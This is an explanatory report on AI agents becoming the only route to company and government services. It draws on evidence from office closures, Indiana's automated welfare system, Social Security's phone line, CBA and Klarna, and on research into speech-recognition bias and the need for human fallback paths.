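# Keeping a way to reach a person when AI agents become the only route to a service

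## How an AI agent becomes the only way into a service

People reach companies and public offices through channels, such as a website form, a phone line, a counter, the post or a chat. Many providers have recently added a new kind of channel, the AI agent, which is software that converses with a person and can act for them, for example by changing a booking or filing a claim. It is built on a language model, a program trained on a very large body of text to produce text of its own. Some providers run the agent alongside their older channels. Others put it in front of those channels or in their place, and a person the agent can't help may then have nowhere else to go.

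### One disputed bill, four channels

Suppose a customer rented a router from her broadband company and returned it by courier in March. Her April bill includes a $140 charge for failing to return it. She has the courier's receipt and wants the company to cancel the charge.

A customer who phones and reaches a menu presses 2 for billing and hears options to check her balance, pay, or arrange to pay later. The menu can do little else. It includes an option to dispute a charge only if a designer thought to add one, and choosing it puts her in a queue for staff because a menu can't examine a receipt.

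A web form takes more work. She has to find it, sign in, choose a category that roughly fits, describe what happened and attach a photograph of the receipt. She then gets a reference number and a dated record of her complaint. Somebody still has to read the complaint later and decide what to do about it.

A clerk at a counter or on the phone lets the customer explain the problem in any order. He can ask which courier she used, notice that the warehouse logged the router under the wrong serial number, and cancel the $140 charge if he has the authority, or get a supervisor if he doesn't. The customer has to travel or wait on hold, and can only reach the clerk during office hours.

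With an AI agent, she can write "you've charged me for a router I sent back" at any hour. The agent checks who she is, looks up the account and the return, and cancels the charge immediately, provided the company has given it access to those records and permission to issue a credit of that size. If the warehouse has recorded the router as "not received" and the agent can't accept a photograph, it can keep politely explaining the charge for as long as she disputes it. She has to notice that the explanation is wrong and know what else she could try.

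### What language models changed

In a phone menu, which the industry calls interactive voice response (IVR), designers write every branch in advance and callers choose among them by pressing keys or speaking. The scripted chatbots that websites used before language models worked in much the same way. They matched a customer's message to a list of expected requests and returned the prewritten reply. If the request wasn't on the list, the customer got an apology or the wrong reply.

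A language model composes each reply from the whole conversation so far, together with the provider's instructions and documents, so it can handle wording that nobody anticipated. *The State Learned to Listen*, an article on the Ukrainian news site razomua.media, describes a simple case in which a user of the state's services portal writes "damaged housing" and the agent suggests eRecovery, the compensation programme for damaged homes. With a menu, the user would have had to know the programme's name or guess which heading it was under.

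To turn a conversational model into an agent, the provider also has to connect it to tools, which are functions in the provider's own computer systems that the model can call, such as looking up an account or issuing a credit. The model selects a tool, the provider's system runs it and returns the result to the conversation, and the model selects the next step. Two agents built on the same model can therefore differ greatly in what they can do for a customer. *RADAR*, by World Bank researchers Jordan, Peixoto and Ramos-Maqueda (2026), makes this distinction between chat systems, which supply answers, and agentic systems, which attempt the task.

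Legal definitions may not distinguish AI agents from chatbots that only answer questions. The June 2026 version of a California bill covered any AI system that gives customers "adaptive, human-like responses", whether or not it can act on an account, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Customer service chatbots* (2026). Statistics can also obscure the difference. In June the US Social Security Administration (2026), which pays public pensions and disability benefits, said automation handled nearly 40 percent of its calls. It describes the system as interactive voice response (IVR), so the figure is little help in estimating how many callers have dealt with an AI agent.

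### Three ways an interface becomes mandatory

An interface is mandatory when it is the only practical way to use a service, either because a rule requires it or because every other way has closed or is hard to find. In the simplest case, a licensing office might have a rule that it accepts applications only through its portal. If an AI agent later replaces the portal's forms, applicants have to use the agent. They can at least read the rule and ask a court or legislature to change it.

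Providers can reach the same result without a rule by closing the other channels or never opening them. The California bill made allowance for large businesses that work mainly online and have no customer phone line. A provider can also replace staff with AI without renaming the channel, so a customer may click the same button as last year and no longer reach a person. For example, Sohail (2026), in *Verizon Replacing Its Customer Service Personnel With AI*, reports that AI now answers the US phone company's "Live Chat" and that customers are complaining about poor replies. This evidence is thin because it rests on complaints.

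Other channels officially exist but are hidden or too slow to use. The California Senate Judiciary Committee describes customers who find a way past the chatbot and then sit on hold for "painfully long durations", and the bill's author complained of calls that end without a resolution. Speed can decide whether a phone line is a real alternative. In August the Social Security Administration (2026) reported that its average time to answer had fallen from 34 minutes in fiscal year 2024 to 0.6 minutes in July 2026. The line was open in both periods, but in 2024 only callers with half an hour to spare could count on it. However, an account of the agency's October results, *Social Security Administration Reports Best Performance in Agency History for FY 2026* (2026), gives 5.6 minutes for the full year and puts the 2024 starting point at 28 minutes. Two members of Congress also disputed the agency's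 claims of better service, according to 401k Specialist's *Social Security’s Bisignano Reports ‘Record Low’ Wait Times, Yet Lawmakers Say Different*.

In all these cases, the router customer needs a human fallback path, which is a way for someone the agent has failed to help to get the same service from a person with the authority to provide it. A phone line whose staff can only repeat the agent's answer doesn't qualify. The path begins at an exit, the point in an automated interaction where a user can leave for a person or another channel. If she leaves for a person, the next step is the handoff, which is the transfer of a user and the record of their case from the agent to a member of staff. If the record isn't transferred, she has to start again.

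Providers often judge their agents by the containment rate, which is the share of contacts that end without reaching staff, whether or not the problem was solved. The resolution rate is the share of contacts in which the problem was solved. If the router customer gives up and pays the $140, her contact raises the containment rate and lowers the resolution rate.

The law can help her in different ways. A right to contact entitles a person to communicate with a human at the provider. *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026), an article from the payments news site PYMNTS, reports that a California law will grant this right from 1 January 2027. A right to another channel entitles a person to use a service without the digital route. A right to human review entitles a person to have someone reconsider a machine's decision. Having one of these rights doesn't give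 her the others, so she might get to speak to a clerk who has no power to reopen the decision about her router.

### Services rebuilt for software callers

A newer way for an AI agent to become mandatory begins with customers' own software. *Your next customer may be an AI agent. Is your business ready?* (Wilson, 2026) describes consumers who send personal agents to compare prices, manage purchases and deal with service providers. In November 2026 the Grok Bot, an agent for paying subscribers, began phoning businesses to negotiate bills and book appointments (PYMNTS, *Grok Bot Calls Customer Service, but Humans Remain on the Hook*, 2026). Users are legally responsible for the calls.

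If much of the traffic comes from software, a provider has reason to build for software. In *From Human Interfaces to Agent Interfaces*, Wang, Mei and colleagues (2026) propose designing for agents from the start, using "invocable capabilities" as the basic unit. Each is a small, self-contained function with a structured interface that an AI agent can run reliably without human help. For the disputed bill, the company might publish an operation that takes an account number, a charge number, a reason and a file, and returns either a cancellation or a refusal with a code, without any page or conversation. Wang and colleagues expect screens to survive, though often as "secondary interfaces for supervision, debugging, and exception handling".

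People without an agent could lose out if a company maintains its agent interface, which handles most requests, and neglects its web page and phone line. A customer might then need her own agent, perhaps a paid one, to get a charge cancelled. This is a projection. Wang and colleagues make a conceptual argument without measurements, and they accept that many systems will have to serve both people and agents.

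Most government services have not reached the point where an AI agent is the only way in. For *RADAR*, Jordan and colleagues tested 166 countries in two ways. They asked four language models everyday questions about 20 public services and scored the answers, mainly on whether official sources supported them. They also sent agents to each country's official site to obtain a birth certificate, stopping where a login was required. On scales of 0 to 10, the answers scored higher than the agents' average performance in every country, by a mean of 2.37 points. Saudi Arabia, for example, scored 8.73 for answers and 3.61 for the agents' performance. The gap was no smaller in richer countries.

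The size of the gap is only a rough guide because the two scales measure different things and the agents tried one service from one region. Models have also improved since the last of those runs, in spring 2026, though a stronger model doesn't help where a site blocks automated visitors outright. For now, a person with a browser can often reach pages that an agent can't.

Jordan and colleagues want governments to narrow the gap with stable web addresses, documented software interfaces and controls that admit authorised agents. The US Government Publishing Office and India's statistics service have already opened interfaces that let AI tools fetch official information, though neither interface carries out transactions. Much of the advice would also help human visitors, because clear pages at fixed addresses are easier for anyone to use. Providers can rebuild for agents without shutting people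 out, so long as they keep testing the human route as well.

### How far adoption has gone

Nobody has counted how many services can now be reached only through an AI agent. The California Senate Judiciary Committee cites a 2022 forecast by the research firm Gartner that chatbots would be the main customer service channel for about a quarter of organisations by 2027. A forecast that old is weak evidence about the present.

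Deutsche Telekom's AI chief, Kartik Sheth, said in September 2026 that agents are replacing the company's phone menus and that the share of calls handled without a human rises every month, according to Dina (2026), in *'It's goosebumps'*. That share is a containment rate, which doesn't measure how many callers got what they wanted. The experience of the cosmetics company L'Oréal suggests that an agent can also make a staffed channel faster instead of replacing it. PYMNTS's *L’Oréal Cuts Customer Service Time 64% With AI* (2026) reports that the company gave AI tools to its human advisers, and the time to handle a case fell by 64 percent. To issue a discount code, an adviser once clicked through about 15 screens over ten minutes, and now types a prompt.

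Ukraine has gone further than any other government in letting an agent complete services for people. Its assistant, Diia.AI, gives guidance on more than 150 services, and the first one it could complete in chat was issuing an income certificate, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Ukraine eyes AI agents that offer government services to citizens automatically*. In May 2026 Ukraine added the agent to the state's mobile app, where it issues residency certificates for adults and children and sends notices of traffic fines with a payment link. *Diia.AI on mobile* (2026), from Ukraine's Ministry of Digital Transformation, describes this as an open beta test of an agent that "is still learning".

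Britain is moving more cautiously. Government Digital Service's *Download the GOV.UK app* (2025) lists an "experimental AI tool" that answers questions in the government's app, alongside ordinary search and browsing. A more ambitious assistant is planned to guide job seekers through government processes and remember their circumstances between visits. Anthropic, the AI company helping to build it, describes a phased pilot before any wider rollout, and FutureScot, a Scottish technology publication, reported that using it would be "entirely optional". Neither tool is mandatory, but they will remain optional only while the other channels stay open and usable.

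### The case for agents

An agent can help people when the office is shut. Jordan and colleagues cite a Google study of how people use its AI products, in which about half of the American conversations about government services and civic obligations took place outside standard working hours. An agent can talk with many people at once, so a provider with enough computing capacity needs no queue. It can also switch languages mid-conversation, whereas an office would have to find an interpreter. However, speaking a language is easier for an agent than getting the local procedure right. In *RADAR*, models were markedly worse at giving the correct official link for low-income countries.

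Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, argued strongly for AI customer support in July 2025, in a conversation with a Federal Reserve official before an audience of bankers. According to the Federal Reserve's *Transcript of Integrated Review of the Capital Framework for Large Banks Conference* (2025), he recalled phone trees, hours on hold and four different people who "do the thing wrong". He said an AI support agent can do "everything that any customer support agent at that company could do" and "does not make mistakes". He concluded that when people call customer support, "you're going to be talking to an AI, and that's fine."

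Altman's company sells the models, and he offered no figures. But his complaint about the old system is fair, and many customers might accept the bargain if the agents were as good as he described. *Customers Are Ditching Companies That Force Them to Talk to an AI* (Tangermann, 2026) reports a survey of 1,001 American adults commissioned by Parloa, which sells customer service agents. Some 85 percent said they would be very or somewhat likely to embrace an automated system that solved their problem nine times in ten. Only 13.6 percent trusted AI with complex requests today, and the most common top complaint, ahead of long holds, was a bot that failed to understand them. A vendor's poll is a poor guide to what people would do, but this one suggests that many customers who now demand a human would accept a machine that worked.

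But a moment later, Altman told the same audience that ChatGPT was a better diagnostician than most doctors, and that he still didn't want to entrust his medical fate to it with no human doctor involved. By his own account, people may still have reasons to want a person for a task that a machine can do better.

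## What menus, forms and staff did, and what happened where they were removed

Menus, forms and staff take and answer requests, as an AI agent can. They also do other work that is easy to overlook until someone removes them. An agent can take over some of that work if its provider plans for it.

### Menus and forms

A menu shows people what they can ask for. The customer with the disputed router charge may not know that her broadband company has a dispute process until she hears "to dispute a charge, press 4". An agent usually opens with an empty text box or a general question, so she has to think of the request herself. The US Social Security Administration (SSA) has a chatbot on its national phone line that answers 74 common questions, according to the SSA Office of the Inspector General's *Social Security Administration's Telephone Metrics* (2025). A caller can't see the list, so she has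 to ask her question to find out whether the chatbot can answer it. A provider can easily fix this by putting buttons for common tasks above the text box, or by having the agent read out the choices when a caller asks.

A form sets out what the provider needs and, once submitted, leaves a dated record. People suffer when an office handles forms badly. *The Effects of Field Office Closures on Social Assistance Take-up and Targeting* (Hicks, 2025) describes welfare offices in British Columbia that could ask an applicant for up to thirty forms. Staff didn't have to provide a checklist of documents and deadlines until after 2008. One applicant with severe depression and two kinds of hepatitis had to produce, among many other documents, an electricity bill, a bank letter confirming that $2,600 in retirement savings was locked away, and estate papers from a sibling.

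An agent could do better than that office by working out from an applicant's answers which documents her case needs, listing only those, and checking each one as it arrives. It can also issue a receipt with a reference number, a date and a copy of the conversation, but only if the provider builds that in. By default, a phone call or chat window leaves the customer with no record. If the agent promises in April to remove the $140 charge and the charge is still there in May, the customer will need that record.

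### What a clerk can do

*Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980), by the political scientist Michael Lipsky, is the classic account of front-line staff such as teachers, police officers and welfare workers. They deal with the public in person, usually with too little time and with rules that don't fit every case, so they have to use their own judgement, which Lipsky called discretion. He argued that their many small decisions add up to the policy the public actually gets.

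At a counter, discretion can mean noticing a need that the visitor hasn't mentioned. A man who comes in to report his wife's death may not know that he qualifies for a survivor's benefit, and a good clerk will bring it up. She can also vouch for someone she recognises when the records disagree, or accept a late form from someone who has just left hospital. She is responsible for what she decides, since the visitor knows who made the decision and her supervisor can ask her to explain it.

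Discretion can also hurt people. Hicks notes that staff in British Columbia could put applicants off by repeatedly asking whether they wanted to continue. In Indiana, a caseworker colluded with members of a church congregation to defraud the state of $62,000 in benefits, and officials came to see personal relationships between staff and clients as an invitation to fraud. Lipsky described how overloaded workers ration their help and favour some clients over others. Software that applies the same rule to everyone is fairer in that respect.

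In *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (2002), the Dutch scholars Mark Bovens and Stavros Zouridis used student grants and traffic fines in the Netherlands to examine who holds discretion when software takes over. Officials had once judged cases individually, then worked through them on screens that guided each step, and finally left most decisions to the system. Discretion passed to the people who designed the system and turned the law into code, and few of the remaining staff decided individual cases.

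AI agents only partly fit this account. Unlike the rule-based systems of 2002, an agent can interpret an unusual request and ask questions that bring out an unstated need. A provider can also authorize it, for example, to cancel charges of up to $200 or extend a deadline by two weeks. But somebody sets those limits in advance, so the agent can make only the kinds of exception its designers foresaw. If the warehouse logged the router under the wrong serial number, an agent with no tool for correcting the log could diagnose the mistake but not fix it.

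Identity checks and responsibility are harder to hand over to agents. An agent can check a passcode or a photograph of a passport, but a person who has neither needs someone allowed to accept other evidence. An agent also can't be disciplined or called to a hearing. The provider remains responsible for what the agent does, but a customer can hold it responsible only if she can reach an employee with the power to correct mistakes.

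### Administrative burden

In *Administrative Burden* (2018), Pamela Herd and Donald Moynihan divide the burden of getting a public service into learning costs, such as finding out that a benefit exists and whether one qualifies; compliance costs, such as filling in forms and attending interviews; and psychological costs, such as stress and stigma. Staff can take on some of this burden for applicants, who have to bear it themselves when the staff are removed.

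Applying for benefits takes considerable effort even with staff to help. Bitler, Cook and colleagues (2025), in *The Intersection of Place and Need*, cite an earlier finding that successful applicants for US food aid (SNAP) spent an average of 6.1 hours applying and made 2.4 trips to an office. One office told them that about 80 percent of its applications still arrived in person, even though it had an online portal. Small obstacles can also have large effects. Recipients must periodically prove that they still qualify, and Homonoff and Somerville (2021), in *Program Recertification Costs*, compared people assigned interviews earlier and later in the month. Those with later dates had less time to rebook a missed interview and were over 20 percent less likely to stay enrolled. People who lost their food aid because of a late date missed an average of $600 in benefits over the next year.

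The economists Albert Nichols and Richard Zeckhauser argued in 1982 that some hassle can be useful. If an agency can't easily tell who needs a benefit, a long queue may put off people who have little need and better uses for their time, which leaves more money for everyone else. An experiment by Amy Finkelstein and Matthew Notowidigdo gives this argument some support. They offered people help in applying for food aid, which brought in applicants who were healthier and qualified for smaller benefits than the usual ones. Herd and Moynihan answer that the people in greatest need are often the least able to cope with paperwork, and that governments sometimes create burdens deliberately. Settling the question for a particular service requires finding out who drops out when the help is removed.

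### When offices close

The best causal evidence predates AI agents. *Who Is Screened Out?* (Deshpande and Li, 2019) studied 118 closures of Social Security field offices in the United States since 2000. These offices help people apply for disability benefits, but medical examiners elsewhere decide who is disabled, so a closure makes applying harder without changing the medical standard.

Deshpande and Li compared areas whose nearest office had just closed with areas whose nearest office would close more than two years later. Comparing them with areas that kept an office would have been misleading, because the agency tended to close offices in areas with fewer people and fewer applications. Nothing the researchers could observe predicted which offices would close first, and applications in the two groups followed parallel paths before the closures. They therefore attributed the gap that opened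 afterwards to the closures, a method called difference-in-differences.

Applications fell by 10 percent and the number of people who received benefits fell by 16 percent. Both declines lasted for at least the two years the researchers followed. The number of recipients fell more because the closures disproportionately deterred people who would have qualified. The approval rate among the remaining applicants therefore fell by about 7 percent (0.84 / 0.90 ≈ 0.93), whereas it would have risen if hassle worked as Nichols and Zeckhauser hoped.

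Applications fell by 34 percent among people whom examiners typically reject at first and approve on appeal. These cases take the most explaining. Applications fell by only 3 percent among people with the most severe and permanent conditions, and by 5 percent among those whom the agency would never have approved. They also fell by 14 percent among people who hadn't finished high school, compared with 5 percent among college graduates, and the poorest applicants dropped out at more than twice the rate of the best paid.

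Deshpande and Li attribute 54 percent of the lost applications to crowding at the neighbouring offices, only 4 percent to the longer drive, and the rest to the other costs of switching offices. The average wait for walk-in visitors rose by nearly five minutes, and applications took 3.4 days longer to process. People who had always used the neighbouring offices suffered too, and the number of new recipients in those areas fell by 9 percent. This may be the study's most useful result for anyone who plans to close one route and keep another, because the remaining route can get worse for everyone who relies on it.

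Being able to apply online seems to have limited the drop in applications. At the time, people could apply online for the insurance programme for disabled workers, but not for the separate programme for poor disabled people. Applications fell by 7 percent for the first and by 14 percent among adults for the second. The two groups also differ in education and income, so the whole difference can't be attributed to online access.

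Deshpande and Li put the social costs of the closures at 5.4 times the benefits, for a total net loss of $1.2 billion. For that estimate, they used the government's view of who deserves benefits. Under a much stricter standard, in which only the most severely disabled deserve them, the closures would be a net gain. Staff of a closed office could usually move to another one nearby, and applicants could still visit or phone someone there. The study therefore measures the effects of having to go further and wait longer for help from a person, and can't show what would happen if there were no person to reach.

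Hicks found a different pattern in British Columbia, which cut its offices from 128 to 64 while moving work to phone lines and a website. A closure reduced the number of local people on welfare by 11.5 percent. The number on disability assistance fell by only 1.6 percent, a drop that could easily be chance. The losses were larger among people who had never received benefits before. The neediest people didn't drop out at a higher rate than others, so these closures reduced take-up without making targeting much worse.

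Moving an office even a short distance can reduce the number of food aid cases nearby. Indiana rents its food aid offices and often relocates them when a lease runs out, so Bitler and colleagues could study the moves as something close to a natural experiment. After an office left a census tract, an area of 1,000 to 8,000 people, food aid cases there fell by 7 to 9 percent over two years. The effect was mostly in cities. Tracts that gained an office seem to have gained cases, but those estimates are too imprecise to rely on.

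Technology has also raised take-up without requiring offices to close. Hicks cites research by Andrew Foote and Stephanie Rennane, who found that a major improvement to Social Security's online application increased both applications and awards. He also cites a 2023 study by Zuo and Powell, who found that broadband access raised the take-up of disability benefits.

### Indiana's automated welfare intake

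Indiana came closer to replacing in-person service. In 2006 its governor, Mitch Daniels, announced a plan to modernise a welfare system that he said had high error rates, fraud and "very poor service to its clients". The state gave IBM a ten-year contract worth $1.3 billion and moved about 1,500 of the welfare agency's 2,200 employees to the company's call centres. People could now apply online or by phone without meeting anyone, though the state still made the final decision on who qualified.

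*Certification and Recertification in Welfare Programs* (Wu and Meyer, 2023) reports that under the old system each family had a caseworker who met them in person and guided them through the whole process. Under the new one, software put tasks in a queue, and clients spoke to a different operator on every call. The call centres soon fell behind, and the backlog of unprocessed or lost documents grew from about 11,000 in December 2007 to nearly 283,000 in early 2009. A single missing document could lead to a refusal, and the refusal notices didn't explain what was wrong. One woman was in hospital with terminal cancer and missed a phone interview that a caseworker who knew her could have moved. She lost her benefits even though she called to explain.

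The new system reached 59 of Indiana's 92 counties between October 2007 and May 2008, before the state halted the expansion because of the problems. Wu and Meyer used records on nearly 3 million recipients, linked to tax data, to compare those counties with the ones that never got the system, leaving out the two most populous. A year after the change, enrolment had fallen by 15 percent in food aid, 24 percent in cash welfare for families (TANF) and 4 percent in Medicaid, the public health insurance programme.

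Much of the difference between the programmes came from how often people had to prove they still qualified, because each renewal was another chance for the system to lose a document or miss a call. Families on cash welfare had to renew every six months and report changes of income in between, while Medicaid recipients usually renewed once a year.

Wu and Meyer found that the new system mostly put off the less needy among new applicants, as the economists' theory about hassle would predict. But among people already enrolled, it mostly removed the needier, including those with lower incomes, less education and more disability. A study of only new applicants would have made the system look well targeted.

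Indiana ended the contract in December 2009 and returned eligibility decisions to local offices, where clients could again meet caseworkers. But four years later, Medicaid enrolment in the affected counties was still 2 percent lower than in the others.

The study is a limited guide to AI agents because it covers one state during a deep recession, and the affected counties were poorer and more rural than the rest. Indiana also changed many things at once, so nobody can say how much of the harm came from losing the caseworkers and how much from lost documents and badly trained operators. A modern agent could answer every call immediately and tell callers exactly which document was missing, which would remove two of the worst failures in Indiana. It wouldn't have helped the woman in hospital unless it had the authority to reschedule her interview or passed her to a person who did.

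### Social Security's phone line

In August 2024 the SSA moved its national phone number to a new platform, which later included the chatbot with 74 answers. From the auditors' description, the chatbot is closer to a question-answering tool than to an agent that completes tasks. Automated services together, including older ones such as ordering a replacement Medicare card, handled about 300,000 calls a month in fiscal year 2024 and almost 2.9 million a month in fiscal year 2025. The number of employees who could answer the national line fell from about 4,700 in October 2024 to just over 4,000 by June 2025.

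Some callers had trouble getting past the bot. John McGing, a former Social Security employee, called the agency in 2025 with an unusual question and got stock answers to common ones. Pressing keys did nothing, he said, and he reached a person only after the bot "glitched or whatever", according to Social Security News (2025), a blog that quotes from KFF Health News' *Social Security Praises Its New Chatbot*. Former officials told KFF that the agency had tested the bot under the previous administration and judged it not ready. Government Executive (2025) reported that senators raised reports of similar problems in a letter that summer, when the agency was planning to extend the bot to its field offices' numbers. These anecdotes don't show how often callers were unable to reach a person.

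The SSA served 68 million callers in fiscal year 2025, up 65 percent, and its average speed of answer fell from a peak of 30 minutes in January to 7 minutes in September. The SSA Office of the Inspector General checked the agency's published phone statistics and found them accurate.

However, that average counts callers who accept a callback as having waited zero minutes. The system offers callbacks when the expected wait is more than five minutes, and nearly three quarters of the callers who reached an employee did so through one. In September 2025, callers who stayed on hold waited an average of 19 minutes and those who chose a callback waited about an hour, so neither group averaged the 7 minutes in the headline. The gap was wider in June, when the average speed of answer was 13.3 minutes but callers who stayed on hold waited 64.5 minutes and a set of test calls averaged an hour and 45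 minutes, according to Nextgov/FCW's *SSA phone wait times longer than publicly reported metrics, per OIG report* (2025).

About 25 million calls in the fiscal year ended without service. Some callers hung up while waiting, some missed the callback, and some heard a message telling them to try later. The agency also cancelled any callback that its staff hadn't made by the end of the day.

Nobody measured properly whether the bot solved people's problems. The agency surveys callers who have spoken to an employee, but not those who dealt only with the bot. Of those who responded, 87 percent said their issue was resolved on first contact. CPA Practice Advisor's *Social Security is Making 'Significant Progress' Toward Digital-First Platform* reports the agency as saying that technology enabled it to resolve 90 percent of calls through "self-service or convenient callbacks". But staff make the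 callbacks, so the figure combines calls handled by software with calls handled by people.

Extra phone staff may explain much of the improvement. In July 2025 the agency began assigning about 1,000 field office employees a day to the national line, and the average speed of answer fell from 13.3 minutes to 7.5 in a month. Those employees couldn't serve visitors on the days they answered phones. The agency told the auditors that it had seen no major problems in the field offices, but the auditors didn't check. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported record backlogs by the end of the year, with up to six million cases pending in the processing centres and 12 million transactions in the field offices.

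The agency has since reported better results. According to *Social Security Administration Reports Best Performance in Agency History for FY 2026*, in fiscal year 2026 it cut the backlog of new disability claims from nearly 1.2 million to 911,000 and the average processing time by 40 days, compared with 2024. It also says it answered a higher share of calls than in any year for more than a decade. These are real gains for callers and claimants, but they don't cover the other backlogged work the Inquirer described, and they came from a combination of a new phone system, reassigned staff and automation.

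The Social Security Administration has not restored the jobs. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *Trump Administration Personnel Policies Harming Social Security Customer Service, Risk Lasting Damage* reports that the agency had about 7,500 fewer employees in January 2026 than a year earlier, including more than 3,000 who had served visitors and callers. The Center is a left-leaning research group that opposes the cuts. In a letter to Senator Susan Collins, the agency said its permanent full-time staff fell 15 percent overall but only 5 percent in field offices.

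The agency did restore some phone access that it had tried to restrict. In April 2025 it began holding phone claims for three days while software checked them for fraud. It dropped the check after the software had flagged two claims out of more than 110,000 and slowed processing by 25 percent, according to a letter from senators published by the Senate Finance Committee. The agency also planned to require people who phoned for certain services to get a security code from their online account first, or go to an office if they couldn't. It later made the code optional, according to AARP, the association for older Americans. Both times, the agency had tried to replace a clerk's judgement about who was calling, then went back to relying on its staff.

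### Commonwealth Bank of Australia

In July 2025 the Commonwealth Bank of Australia (CBA) announced that it would cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing a voice bot to sort incoming calls. The bank expected the bot to reduce calls by 2,000 a week, but calls increased and managers had to roster overtime, according to The Market Online's *'Not redundant': CBA walks back AI-led job cuts after workload misfire* (2025). The Finance Sector Union took the case to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal. *CBA reverses AI-driven job cuts after Fair Work challenge* (2025) reports that the bank conceded there that workloads had risen.

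On 21 August the bank reversed the decision and apologised to the employees. It admitted that it "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations" (quoted in the Cootamundra Herald). The employees could keep their jobs, move to other roles or leave voluntarily (Crozier, 2025, *CBA to keep roles it had reviewed after installing AI bot*).

There is little evidence that the AI failed, though the case is often told that way. The bank misjudged how many people it needed. It didn't publish how many callers the bot helped or whether the bot caused the extra calls, which may have had another cause. The bank had planned to cut the jobs based on a forecast, within weeks of the bot's arrival, and could still reverse the decision because most of the staff hadn't yet left.

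### Klarna

Klarna, a Swedish company that lets shoppers pay later, stopped hiring and let its workforce shrink. It said that its AI assistant, built on OpenAI's technology, was doing the work of 700 full-time customer service agents, according to Fortune (2024). The assistant handled about two thirds of customers' inquiries. Klarna reported that response times fell by 82 percent and repeat issues by 25 percent, according to Outsource Accelerator, a trade site. The drop in repeat issues is the better evidence of improved service, because customers who contact a company again about the same problem usually haven't had it solved. If the figure is right, many customers got better service than before.

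But in May 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said the company had given too much weight to cost and had ended up with "lower quality" (Fortune, 2025). He gave no figure for the decline. His remark and the company's numbers can both be true, since an assistant can speed up common requests and still handle difficult ones badly, and an average over all inquiries would hide that.

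Klarna restored a way to reach a person, but it didn't rebuild its old support department. It began a trial with freelancers who work remotely and log in when needed, a model Siemiatkowski compared to Uber. He said it was critical to make clear to customers that there will be "always a human if you want", according to PYMNTS's *Klarna Focuses on Human-Powered Customer Service*. The company kept leaving other vacancies unfilled and told Fortune that it was "very much still AI-first". Siemiatkowski later said the change wouldn't mean mass rehiring, ITPro reported. By early 2026, Klarna estimated that its assistant did the work of more than 850 full-time agents, according to Sacra's *Klarna Monetizes Premium Human Support*, so the assistant's share of the work seems to have grown after the supposed retreat from AI.

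## Whom the agent fails, and at which step

Klarna's averages can't show which customers got the worse service. Following a single request from start to finish helps identify them, because different people fail at different steps, and failing at any one can leave a user without the service. The user needs a device and a connection, and she has to prove who she is. The system has to receive her words correctly, and the agent has to understand what she means and have some way of dealing with her case. She also has to notice if its answer is wrong.

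### A device and a connection

Kenya's government offers more than 22,000 services through a website called eCitizen, including tax filing, student loans and passports. The site consists mostly of forms and isn't an AI agent, but it shows who drops out before an agent could help them. *AI for eGovernance* (Amol and Wanzare, 2026) draws on six interviews and an eleven-person discussion, which together included fifteen users and two support staff. The researchers chose people who were easy to reach and focused on the young, so the study can identify barriers but can't measure how common they are.

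About 81 percent of Kenyans have smartphones by the official measure, but the platform works as though everyone did. Many people who can't use it alone pay cyber café attendants to use it for them. A support officer for the tax service said that over half of its traffic still comes from cafés. One first-time applicant for a student loan went to a café because the forms were too long and complicated to complete on a phone. Attendants hurry when queues are long, and some students have lost their funding because of attendants' typing mistakes. Kenya also has walk-in offices, but they are unevenly spread, and rural areas often have none.

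An AI agent that answers ordinary phone calls could help some of these people, since they would need neither a smartphone nor the ability to read. But they would depend on the agent to recognise their speech.

### Proving who is calling

Voice agents often fail before they get to the caller's request. *τ-Voice* (Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) tested three commercial voice models on 278 customer service tasks for a shop, an airline and a phone company. Software played the callers, using synthetic voices. The researchers scored each call mainly by whether the company's records were correct at the end.

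Researchers examined 91 failed calls and found that identity checks were the main obstacle. They had instructed the agents to ask callers to spell their names and email addresses letter by letter, but the agents still got these details wrong and couldn't start on the request without a match. People with uncommon names or unfamiliar accents probably suffer most.

A keypad code would avoid the spelling problem, but it wouldn't help someone who has lost the phone that receives the code or whose name differs between two official records. Websites can fail at this step too. Amol and Wanzare describe Kenyans who faced repeated login loops while applying for passports and certificates of good conduct.

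### Being heard correctly

Researchers usually measure speech recognition by the word error rate, which is the number of words the system gets wrong, leaves out or adds, divided by the number the speaker said. In 2020 Allison Koenecke and colleagues tested five commercial systems and found roughly double the error rate for speakers of African American English. Companies have since replaced those systems with much larger ones.

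The gap between accents has persisted in newer speech recognition systems. In *Connecting the Dots*, Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) ran 16 systems released between 2021 and 2025 on eight sets of English recordings. In each set, they compared a standard American or southern British accent with the accent that had the most errors. The average gap ranged from 9 percentage points, for Irish speakers, to 26 points, for Vietnamese speakers reading from *The Little Prince*. It narrowed significantly in only two of the eight sets, and in one of those it widened again with the newest systems. Picking the worst accent each time makes the gap larger than most speakers would experience, and several of the systems are research models that a company is unlikely to use on its phone line. Still, the results make it doubtful that each new release is better for everyone.

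*Disentangling Phonological and Morphosyntactic Contributions to ASR Bias in African American English* (Mojarad and Tang, 2026) looks for the features of speech that cause speech recognition errors, using 10,036 utterances from 223 African American speakers. Leaving out "is" or "are", as in "She happy", raised the error rate across the utterance, while shortening "test" to "tes'" mostly affected that one word. Larger or better-trained versions of a system made fewer errors overall, but the effects of these features didn't consistently shrink.

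The choice of supplier also matters. When Ray and colleagues gave their simulated shoppers a range of accents, xAI's model went from completing 48 percent of tasks to 30 percent, while Google's went from 45 to 44 percent. Synthetic accents are a rough substitute for real ones, so the exact figures deserve little weight.

For *Mind the Accent Gap* (2026), Haq, Rudovic and colleagues at the British bank NatWest recorded 90 people asking questions about their spending. Most of the systems they tested handled Scottish speakers about as well as speakers from southern England. But when the researchers made one system process speech in one-second pieces, to imitate a live conversation, its error rate for Scottish speakers rose from 11.4 to 22.2 percent, while the rates for the other groups rose by one to three points. A bank that tested only complete recordings would have missed this. Training another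 system on British-accented banking questions cut the gap between the best-served and worst-served groups from 2.3 points to 1.5.

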